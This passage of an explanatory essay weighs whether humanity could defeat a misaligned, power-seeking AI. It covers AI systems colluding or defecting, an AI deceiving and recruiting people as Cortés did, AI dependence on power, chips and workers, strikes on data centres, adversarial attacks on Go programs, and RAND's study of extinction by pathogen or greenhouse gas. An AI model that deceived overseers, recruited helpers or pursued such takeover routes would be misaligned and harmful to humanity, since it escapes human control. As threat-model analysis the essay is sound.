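Some machines might fight on the human side. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI trying to gain power would face a better-defended world than the present one. Companies and governments would probably have their own AI to watch for intruders and respond to attacks. An AI that is extremely good at hacking by present standards might still fail against the defences of its own time. It might also outperform every human expert but lose to a large organisation with good AI. Other misaligned AIs could also get in its way, since their goals might conflict with its own as much as with humanity's.

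Karnofsky's scenario simply assumes that the AI systems cooperate with each other, which is a serious weakness. If half of them helped to hunt down the other half, their advantages in speed and numbers would largely cancel out.

But the defenders might be misaligned too. Suppose five AI systems guard a network and each has a 20% chance of siding with an attacker. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five do so is about 0.03%. If all five are copies of one model with the same flaw, it could be as high as 20%. Buying the systems from different companies would help, but perhaps less than hoped. Kundu and colleagues cite evidence that models from different companies make similar errors and are vulnerable to similar attacks.

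Wijk and colleagues faced a version of this problem. They had too many records to read themselves, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the records, even though the same model had taken part in the attack. They caught the agents making mistakes but not lying, though they say they can't rule out that the agents deliberately misled them.

Carlsmith adds that trustworthy AI might be more expensive or less capable than risky AI, which would put careful defenders at a disadvantage. AIs on the defending side could also defect during the war. A misaligned AI might work loyally for years because rebellion looked hopeless, then join in once other AI systems had thrown society into chaos. The first few days of a war would then matter a great deal, because an early human success might keep many undecided machines obedient.

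Even machines that never united could leave humans without power. Carlsmith again compares humans with chimpanzees, which have gained no power even though people fight each other and no single person or government rules the world. Division among machines would protect humans only if some machines worked for them or needed them enough to protect them. Carlsmith also considers humans sharing power with misaligned AIs they couldn't defeat, but he doubts this would be stable, because the AIs would still have reasons to seek more power.

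### Human rivalries

Humans would have at least as much trouble staying united as machines would. Carlsmith imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees cleverer than people. The chimpanzees will design vaccines or plan military campaigns in return for food and entertainment. Everyone knows they might seize power if they got the chance, but a politician who refuses their help loses to one who accepts it, and armies and companies have the same problem. People would probably give the chimpanzees more and more influence, and rival states could do the same with AI they didn't fully trust.

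Wars between humans would add to the pressure. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that researchers have paid too little attention to civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts in which great powers don't fight each other directly. In 2024, 61 armed conflicts involved at least one state, the most in any year since records began in 1946.

They suggest such wars could make a loss of control more likely. An army short of time and soldiers might use an AI before anyone had tested it properly. A government that had lost many of its officials might let AI take over intelligence work and decision-making, giving a misaligned system information and authority it wouldn't otherwise have. The confusion of war would also make it harder to notice that something was wrong, or to tell an AI's attack from an enemy state's.

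Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their paper, and all of it depends on smaller states and armed groups obtaining very capable AI. Armies at war also have good reasons to want weapons that obey orders. The argument is strongest for fragile states in long wars, where Goldstein also expects an AI rebellion to have the best chance.

Small wars can also divide the great powers. Kempkey and colleagues count six outside states involved in Sudan's war, and note that opposing great powers now back India and Pakistan. Two powers arming opposite sides of a war would find it hard to share what they knew about a dangerous AI.

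Enemies sometimes unite against a greater threat. The United States and the Soviet Union fought together against Nazi Germany, but the Soviet Union had a non-aggression pact with Germany until the Germans invaded. An AI that attacked everyone at once might unite humanity, but one that kept quiet or offered to help one government against another probably wouldn't.

### People who would help an AI

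Some people might work directly for an AI. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and threats as ways to recruit them. An AI might promise wealth, power or better health, and the promise of health could mean a lot to someone with a dying child. In the persuasion experiments, AI got only small favours from strangers.

Others might help because an AI persuaded them that humans were mistreating AI systems. Carlsmith notes that a power-seeking AI would have a reason to make this argument whether or not it was true, and he expects it to be true in at least some cases. The AI's supporters might include thoughtful people who saw themselves as opponents of slavery.

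An AI's most useful human helpers would be those who already had power. It could back a politician, a company, a dictator or a terrorist group and gain influence as they did. A dictator who took an AI's advice on every important matter might believe that it worked for him. Many of the soldiers on the AI's side would then be following what looked like ordinary orders from their own government.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

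Small forces have sometimes conquered large populations by dividing them. In a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo uses three such conquests to argue that a fairly weak AI might take over the world.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. The Aztec empire had several million people, but he won over local groups who resented its rule. For the final assault on the capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up about 1% of his army. After the victory, the Spanish broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

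Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers in 1532, during a civil war. He captured the emperor, Atahualpa, who felt safe because he had some 40,000 men nearby, according to the Macmillan textbook *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. Pizarro then ruled through puppet emperors and allied with some of the Inca generals. Afonso de Albuquerque of Portugal usually had about a thousand men, but by 1513 he had seized ports that controlled much of the Indian Ocean trade. He too relied on local allies, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did.

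Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors won because they had somewhat better technology and were somewhat more cunning in strategy and diplomacy. He attributes the cunning to experience of earlier conquests. The conquerors weren't united either. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war among themselves. Kokotajlo concludes that people should imagine a war between humans and "humans-with-AI-advisers" instead of one between humans and robots. The humans with AI advisers might win and then discover that the advisers were in charge.

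Kokotajlo says he is not a historian and had not studied the cases in detail. Readers objected that disease, more than cunning, defeated the Aztecs and Incas. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* credits smallpox as much as military strength for the fall of the Aztec capital. Kokotajlo answers that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, and that Afonso won without any epidemic. But Afonso only wanted ports, so his success doesn't show that a small force could rule an empire without the help of an epidemic. The safer conclusion is that a small force with modest advantages can take over a society already in chaos.

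The comparison with Cortés shows that an AI might need few soldiers of its own. His allies mostly fought for their own reasons, against an enemy they had hated before he arrived. An AI could find many people with similar grudges.

The Spanish conquest is a less helpful comparison for how the AI would stay in charge afterwards. The Spanish had swords and horses, and more settlers kept arriving while disease reduced the local population. An AI without robots would have to rely on some armed humans to control the others. Dictators rule this way, but their soldiers sometimes overthrow them.

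Kokotajlo also asks why no local ruler played the Spanish off against each other. He suggests that the conquerors were "united in the ways that mattered", perhaps because they had more in common with each other than with the people they conquered. Nobody knows whether AI systems would be similarly united. Humans may know their own AI systems much better than the Aztecs knew the Spanish, and could offer some of those systems a better deal for changing sides.

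People today also know what happened to Cortés's allies. That might make them warier of allying with an AI, but only if they knew they were dealing with one.

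## What do machines need that humans could take away?

In 2026, people still provide the chips, electricity and cooling that AI runs on. If humans could withhold these from a hostile AI of roughly human ability without ruining themselves, they might beat it without having to outfight it.

### The chain that keeps an AI running

| Need | How concentrated it is | How soon its loss would matter | What could replace it |
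| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | A few lines and transformers feed each site | Minutes to days, depending on backup power | Generators, gas turbines or solar panels on site |
| Cooling | Each site has its own plant | Minutes | Spare pumps and chillers, if they survive |
| New chips | One Taiwanese company makes most advanced AI chips | Years | Stockpiles and older chips; a new factory takes years |
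| Networks | A few cable routes carry most traffic between some regions | At once for coordination, but each site keeps running | Other cables, satellites |
| Buildings | Large, fixed and hard to hide | At once, for the copies inside | Spare capacity elsewhere; a new site usually takes a year or more |
| Human workers | Probably tens of millions, in many countries | Days to months | Other people, or robots that don't exist yet |

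A data centre that loses grid power switches to batteries, which usually last a few minutes, and then to diesel generators. Operators typically store enough fuel for one to three days. Humans could therefore shut down an ordinary site within days by cutting its power lines and stopping fuel deliveries. But power can come back quickly. When Russia attacked energy infrastructure in Kharkiv, Ukraine, on 26 January 2026, the internet company Cloudflare saw traffic from the region fall by about half, then recover the next day as power returned.

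An AI could prepare for a power cut by generating its own electricity. The 160,000 copies in the smaller version of Karnofsky's scenario would need about 16 megawatts. Solar panels average perhaps a fifth of their peak output, so the site would need batteries for the night and about 80 megawatts of panels, which is an ordinary solar farm covering one to two square kilometres. The 300 million copies in the full scenario would need about 3,000 square kilometres of panels, an area larger than Luxembourg.

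Data centres lose cooling faster than they lose power. A modern rack of AI chips can draw about 120 kilowatts, enough to heat 100 litres of water by 30°C in under two minutes. If the cooling pumps stop, the chips have to slow down or switch off almost immediately, but they normally still work afterwards.

Dirt does more lasting damage. The Russian internet company Yandex cooled some of its servers with outside air. When Ukrainian drones set fire to its data centres in October 2026, that air carried soot into the racks, causing widespread short circuits. Cleaning the servers could take up to half a year, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia*, which summarises an investigation by the outlet T-invariant.

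New chips are the hardest item to replace, but an AI could do without them the longest. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Losing both companies would limit an AI's growth long before it threatened the AI's existence, because the chips already in use would keep working. Meta reported in 2024 that faulty chips or chip memory had interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model roughly 200 times in 54 days, on 16,384 chips. Even if each fault had permanently destroyed a chip, the loss would be about 8% a year, and half the chips would still work after eight years, though older chips may fail faster.

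Cutting networks would isolate an AI but not stop it. Cutting the cables through the Red Sea, for example, would remove more than 90% of the data capacity between Europe and Asia, according to TeleGeography figures in UA.News' *Iran warns of possible attacks on regional data centers and cables*. If copies of an AI at different sites lost every connection, they couldn't coordinate or break into distant computers, but the copies at each site could keep working. Humans would also lose the networks they needed to organise a response.

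Technicians deal with faults in all these systems every day. The number of data-centre fires and power failures has doubled since 2024, according to DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024*, though some of the increase may reflect the larger number of data centres. An AI could bribe or threaten the staff of one building, but it would have much more trouble doing the same to everyone who mines the metals, makes the chips and runs the power stations.

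### What self-sufficiency would require

Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used, has proposed a test for self-sufficient AI. An AI population passes if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. She defines the population to include the chips, the industries that produce and power them, and the robots that maintain those industries.

At first, the robots would have to maintain existing power stations, grids and buildings. For a while, the AI systems could run more copies of themselves on the same chips by making their software more efficient. After that, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. In the longer term, they would also need to find new raw materials, cope with pollution from their own factories and protect themselves against rare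 disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

An AI that knew how to do all this would not be self-sufficient if humans still did the work. Suppose it could operate robots well enough to run a power grid, but power companies still employed people for repairs. If everyone died, the grid might fail before the AI could build enough robots. Cotra expects this gap between what AI can do and what it is used for to last no more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers would hurry to automate.

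An AI that wiped out humanity before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. This gives humans some protection against deliberate extinction, but less against defeat. Cotra thinks an AI could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for important physical work.

### Ten years or fifty?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagree about when AI will pass this test. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

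Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world usually take longer to spread than people expect. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled Starship robots delivered lunches. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though he doesn't think they needed any major technical breakthrough. Waymo's self-driving cars now work too, but he expects that most taxis won't be driverless for years.

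Lee also thinks today's humanoid robots are far from good enough. Human hands have many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. Human bodies can work for decades and heal small injuries, while a robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Even after engineers build a prototype that matches a human body, he expects that producing 100 million to a billion cheap, reliable robots will take another 10 to 20 years.

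Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because they have bad "brains". If so, better AI could quickly make existing designs useful. Production is already growing. Companies are shipping roughly 50,000 humanoids a year, judging by the counts for the first half of 2026. If that number doubled every year, the total ever shipped would pass 10 million in 2033 and 100 million in 2036.

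The 2036 figure fits Cotra's forecast only if the robots last. If each one broke beyond repair after a week, only about a million would be working at any time in 2036, despite production of more than 50 million that year. This is why Lee emphasizes repairs. Steady doubling for ten years is also an optimistic assumption, since few factories have found a use for these robots yet.

Lee's other argument is about tacit knowledge, the skills workers have but nobody has written down. He imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because the thousands of people in Taiwan who know which settings a particular machine needs would be gone. An AI that had read every textbook could have the same trouble.

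Cotra answers that companies will train AI on those skills because doing so would be profitable. TSMC can't make chips fast enough to meet the demand she expects, and a shortage of trained workers makes it harder to open factories elsewhere. She also expects future AI to learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error, as people do. Lee agrees that new chip factories would be profitable but doubts that automation would help much, since machines probably do most of the routine work already and people are kept on to handle unusual problems.

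Cotra and Lee both allow for a route without humanoid robots. Cotra thinks a superintelligence might direct laboratory work to produce tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades. An older paper, Yamakawa's *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), lists 21 technologies that an AI would need to sustain itself and concludes that complete independence could take more than a century. But Yamakawa got the difficulty ratings for these technologies by asking chatbots, so the ratings are weak evidence.

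Lee has the better evidence about how robots have spread so far. Cotra's forecast depends on AI research speeding up so much that this history becomes a poor guide. To settle the question, both would watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how good the robots' hands are, and Lee would pay particular attention to cost and repairs. If robotics advanced rapidly but companies made few humanoids, Lee would take it as a sign that companies were automating 95 to 99% of a job and hiring a person for the rest. Cotra puts less weight on humanoids and wants someone to map how much human work each stage of AI production still requires.

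### How few people would be enough?

An AI might need very few people long before it could do without them entirely. Cotra asks Lee to imagine workers with no special training who wear cameras and earpieces so an AI can see what they see and tell them what to do. Lee thinks such a society could be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

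Cotra and Lee disagree about how many humans the machines would need. Cotra asks whether millions of robots could manage with only thousands of humans to help them. Lee thinks many more people would be necessary because their jobs are so spread out. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. People who climb telephone poles or crawl under floors to connect cables also have to be where the work is.

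Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. If the true number were 40 million, a hostile AI would need the help of about one in every 200 people alive, including many with rare skills. If that number fell to 1,000, the AI would need about one in eight million. At that point a few willing helpers or prisoners might be enough, and a strike by everyone else would achieve little.

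Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, offers another way to track the decline. AI reaches "adequacy" in an industry when the industry could produce anything at all without people. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would slow the industry more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output. Computer chess is already at supremacy, but farming is not even at adequacy, since tractors and harvesters would stand idle if nobody could work on farms.

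If AI had reached only adequacy in AI production, humans could still seriously threaten it by refusing to work. Output might fall by 99%, and the AI could struggle to replace what it lost in a war. That threat would weaken as AI approached parity and disappear at supremacy. Cotra thinks AI systems that reached supremacy in AI production could easily take over the world, partly because countries would by then depend on fully automated armed forces.

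### Sabotage and missiles

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how states might attack one another's AI projects. The paper argues that any great power would try to stop a rival from building a superintelligence, because the AI would endanger other states whether the rival kept control of it or lost it. Each power could sabotage the other's project, which would discourage both from racing ahead. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

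An attacker would start with spying and covert sabotage. Insiders might tamper with training data, or hackers might make chips fail more often, and the victim could mistake the results for ordinary bugs. If that didn't work, the attacker could openly hack cooling systems or nearby power stations, and finally fire missiles at the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They argue nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and that building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

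Critics doubt that MAIM would work as intended. In March 2025, the RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence and the assumption that attacks would reliably stop a rival. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that states might not recognise in time that a project had become dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves acknowledge that AI development may one day need fewer chips and fewer large sites, which would leave an attacker without obvious targets.

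These doubts matter even more for a rogue AI, which might already have copied itself around the world. MAIM is meant to stop a project before it succeeds, when the weights may exist in only one place and the AI can't yet resist.

### Data centres under fire

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third data centre in Bahrain. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes these as the first military strikes on public cloud infrastructure and judges that Iran very probably targeted the sites deliberately. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) notes that the sites had guards, fences and alarms, which keep out intruders but don't stop drones.

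AP's early report found only limited, local disruption. Six weeks later, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) described severe effects that spread well beyond the region. When one data centre fails, AWS normally moves its work to neighbouring ones, but this doesn't work if an attacker hits several at once. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that by September the company still couldn't recover data stored only in one of its three UAE zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or copies.

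On 23 September, a Russian attack destroyed a data centre in Kyiv owned by MiroHost. The attack affected only about one in 20 of the company's clients because MiroHost had reserved computers in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, Chris Stokel-Walker reports in Scientific American.

Ukraine retaliated in October by hitting three of Yandex's six data centres in four days. The attacks shut down two and disabled several modules at the third, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Payments, email and navigation failed across Russia. Replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive, according to an industry source in The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

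Yandex lost much less data than computing power. In November it said it had recovered 97.16% of the affected customer data, and customers who had switched on its backup tools lost nothing, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*. But the attacks shut down all three of its AI supercomputers. One of them, Galushkin, had 1,088 Nvidia A100 chips, and American export rules prevent Yandex from simply replacing it, according to Centrum.cz's Czech article *Ukrajinské drony smetly superpočítač Galuškin*.

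An AI under attack would probably fare much like Yandex and MiroHost. It could protect its weights cheaply by keeping copies in several countries, but this wouldn't protect its computing power. Each strike would reduce the number of copies it could run, and recovery might take months or years.

Humans would have to hit many sites to reduce that number much. Galushkin had only about a hundredth as many chips as a leading company might use to train one model. AWS alone has 39 regions with at least three zones each, or at least 117 zones. If humans still controlled most of these buildings, they could switch off the computers instead of bombing them, but they would lose the banking, communications and other services that ran there.

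The largest AI sites are the easiest to find and hit. A planned campus in the UAE was originally to cover ten square miles, according to Connor Martin in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Iran has threatened the campus by name. On 30 November, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council again threatened US-linked data centres in the region (Cook 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*).

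Data centre operators can put screens around generators and hang nets to hide where equipment is, and the UAE is considering underground sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Companies would add these defences to protect against other humans, but the defences could also make it harder for humans to destroy an AI that later took over the buildings.

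### Cutting off the drones

An AI that fought with drones would also need radio links, because its best reasoning would take place in distant data centres. A typical small drone sends video to its pilot by radio and receives commands the same way. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies, so the drone can no longer pick out the signal. Other jammers block satellite navigation. An AI pilot in a data centre would lose contact with a jammed drone just as a human pilot does.

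Armies in Ukraine get around jamming in two ways. Some drones unroll a thin optical fibre behind them, often for 10 kilometres or more, and nobody can jam the signal inside it. Others carry software that takes over for the last part of the flight, after a human has chosen the target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, reported in 2025 that this software raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. Those figures are estimates from people in the field, not the results of a controlled trial.

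Onboard autonomy would make jamming much less useful against a hostile AI, but not useless. A small drone can't carry the racks of chips that a leading model runs on, so it has to use a much simpler model that can follow a vehicle but may not detect a trick. If its links were jammed, even a superintelligence would have to rely on fairly stupid drones, at least until it could fit better models onto small chips.

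Simple models can be easy to fool. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre describes a test in which US Marines helped DARPA engineers train a system to detect approaching people. After six days of training, eight Marines tried to reach the system unnoticed. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight.

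The system had learned to recognise people who walked, so it failed to detect the Marines when they moved in other ways. A leading model of 2026 has been trained on far more varied data and would probably flag a moving cardboard box as suspicious. The test was small, and the story comes from a DARPA official rather than a published study. It still shows how a machine that performs well in training can fail against opponents who are free to behave strangely.

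### How amateurs beat a superhuman Go program

A much stronger AI has shown a similar weakness. Go is a board game in which players try to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Computers have beaten the best humans at it since 2016, and the program KataGo plays well above the level of any human champion. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although ordinary amateurs could easily beat the new program.

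The program won by letting KataGo form a ring around a small group of the program's stones, then surrounding that ring from outside. KataGo seemed not to detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Human players could learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, used it to win 14 of 15 games without help from a computer during play.

KataGo's developers added examples of the trap to its training. In a 2024 paper, Tom Tseng, Pelrine, Gleave and colleagues tested this defence and two more. For the others, they trained a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, and built a Go program with a different kind of neural network. Newly trained attackers beat all three, winning 91%, 81% and 78% of their games. Most of the successful attacks were new variations on the ring.

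These results suggest that greater skill doesn't automatically remove such flaws. They should be easy to fix in Go, because the rules never change and a program can practise against itself millions of times. War offers far more ways to surprise an opponent. If all copies of an AI shared a flaw, humans could exploit it everywhere until the AI corrected it.

A more general AI might recover faster than KataGo, which can't read about its defeats or analyze why an opponent is playing oddly. An AI that lost one factory to a strange trick could warn its other copies or handle anything unusual more cautiously, so the trick might work only once.

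Humans would also have to find the flaw. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker over a huge number of practice games, during which they could consult KataGo's network. In a war, humans could do something similar only if they still had a copy of the enemy's weights and enough chips to run it. The AI's developer would probably have both at the start, but the copy would become less useful if the AI kept retraining itself.

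## What do humans need that machines could take away?

Humans also have weaknesses that an enemy could exploit everywhere, and most are physical. People die after about three days without water. They breathe the same air, so a disease can spread through a whole population. A machine can't catch a disease, and an AI model that loses power is still intact when the power returns, even years later. But people can live without electricity, as nearly everyone did until the late nineteenth century. There were fewer than two billion people then, though, and most lived close to the land that fed them.

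Most people now live in cities and towns, where electric pumps bring water and take away sewage, and lorries restock the shops every few days on routes planned by software. Governments call such systems critical infrastructure because they keep a population alive and organised. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper about AI accidents, describes power lines and communication networks as ties that hold the parts of society together. Trouble can spread along the same ties, an idea Jackson borrows from Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems so complex and tightly connected that nobody can foresee how failures will interact.

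### How quickly a country stops and restarts

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, a cascade of voltage problems blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. Spain lost about 15 gigawatts of generation in five seconds, roughly 60% of demand. Trains stopped, traffic lights went dark and card payments failed. Phones and the internet lasted longer because their equipment had batteries. According to Cloudflare, internet traffic in Portugal fell by about half immediately and by about 90% over the next five hours. Hospitals ran on generators. Engineers restored the main transmission network shortly after midnight in Portugal and at about four in the morning in Spain, with help from power lines to France and Morocco.

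On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, fewer than 1% of the world's total. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, and it took about ten days to get 99% of the affected computers working again. Delta Air Lines cancelled some 7,000 flights, hospitals postponed operations, and emergency phone lines failed in several US states.

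Nobody was trying to stop the repairs in either case. A hostile AI could delete the software operators need to restore power, or attack again as soon as the power came back. But people can endure far more than a day without power. Russia has attacked Ukraine's power system repeatedly since 2022, and Ukraine has kept fighting.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Cutting off power and water could kill a great many people, but probably not everyone. In May 2025, the RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which asks whether an AI could kill everyone by other means. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They examined three threats and considered only whether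 an AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try.

| Threat | What RAND concluded | What stands in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | Too few warheads to reach everyone or ruin all farmland |
| Pathogens | Extinction is possible, but RAND couldn't say how likely | Isolated communities would have to be found and killed |
| Potent greenhouse gases | Could make the Earth uninhabitable, but AI's part in this is unclear | Large-scale production would have to escape notice |

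In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer imagines an AI that somehow launches all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. This overstates the threat, since most of them are in storage. Even so, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and some people would survive.

Vermeer gives the example of a pathogen that kills 99.99% of people. In a world of about 8.2 billion, about 820,000 would survive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Even a pathogen that killed 99.9999% would leave about 8,200 people.

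The sum assumes that everyone catches the disease. If 1% of people avoided infection, 82 million would survive however deadly it was. The RAND team thought an attacker probably could achieve nearly 100% lethality among the infected, so people's best protection would be isolation. Some communities would certainly isolate themselves once they knew what was happening. The AI would then have to reach them, but the infrastructure it relied on "would almost certainly shut down" by that time, according to the RAND report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

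Greenhouse gases were the strongest challenge to the researchers' hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Making the planet uninhabitable would take less of them, by mass, than the plastic people produce each year. The researchers called this a true extinction threat that could falsify their hypothesis, though they couldn't see why the attacker would need AI.

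So RAND did not confirm its hypothesis. Studying three threats could not have confirmed it anyway, because an AI might find another or combine several. RAND accepts that a capable attacker would probably use more than one method.

They also concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had four things:

- the goal of causing it
- control over the physical systems involved
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it and didn't notice what it was doing
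- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

Current AI is closer to being able to persuade people than to keep running without them. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

An AI might cause extinction without intending to. RAND argues that nobody could accidentally release enough greenhouse gas to cause extinction, because the attacker would have to hide the work from human observers. But a self-sufficient AI that had already defeated humanity would not need to hide. It might overheat the planet simply because its factories tolerated heat better than people do.

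### An AI in control could take its time

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) makes a broader version of this objection. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, and can decide what to do with the population afterwards. An AI that had won control could take as long as it liked to cause extinction and could use any means, even ordering some of its subjects to kill the others.

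The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which it says killed 1,150 people. The Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, then surrendered. On these figures, Germany needed to kill only about 0.013% of the population to take control.

The Dutch surrendered in 1940 after Germany bombed Rotterdam, but the German army had already broken through their defences, and thousands of other people died in the five days of fighting. In the months that followed, German bombing killed about 43,000 civilians in Britain, about 0.09% of the population. That is seven times the share of the Dutch population killed in Rotterdam, but Britain didn't surrender, partly because Germany couldn't land an army there. An AI that could kill from a distance but had no robots or human soldiers to occupy a country might also fail to make it surrender.

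RAND could also reply that it deliberately asked a narrow question. Its answer is useful to anyone who wants to know whether a sudden attack could end the species, but it doesn't settle whether humans would win a war, because they could lose and still survive.

If 820,000 people were left, as in RAND's calculation, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors. They couldn't run its power station or defend the city against an army. RAND also notes that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. *Extinction of the human species*, a research review, mentions past cataclysms that might have wiped out humans had they been alive at the time.

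If the AI still needed human workers, it would have lost the war too, and the survivors might eventually rebuild. If it was self-sufficient, the survivors would live wherever it left them room.

### Could an AI direct untrained people in a laboratory?

An AI without capable robots would need people to do its laboratory work. Experienced biologists would be the most useful, but also the most likely to realise what they were making. An AI might therefore prefer to guide people with no training, if it could.

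*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, help such people. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus not known to cause disease. Hong and colleagues randomly divided them into two groups. One could use the internet but not AI, and the other could use both, with the models' safety filters off. Nobody taught either group how to do the work.

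Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed all three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI may have helped people grow cells, since 69% of the AI group succeeded versus 55% of the other group, but the difference could be due to chance. The AI group also got further on average before failing. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

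Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that watching someone else do the work helped more than written advice. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for a DNA assembly task. Over the eight weeks, people in the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the other group became more convinced that it would have helped.

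The trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time, and a tripling about three quarters of the time.

The trial also made the work easier than a real project. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately, so even those who succeeded hadn't shown they could carry out the whole process. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have been published. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. An AI at war could also pay experienced people, or watch its helpers through a camera and correct them as they worked.

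### The case for stronger defences

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks people who expect humanity to lose often forget that its defences can improve too. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) criticises a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the scenario's darker ending, a superintelligence called Consensus-1 spreads quiet infections through the world's major cities in 2030, then triggers them all at once. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

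Buterin objects that in this scenario, AI has already cured cancer and is covering the prairies with factories. If the most powerful AI can do that by 2030, he argues, the second most powerful should be able to put air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors in people's buildings.

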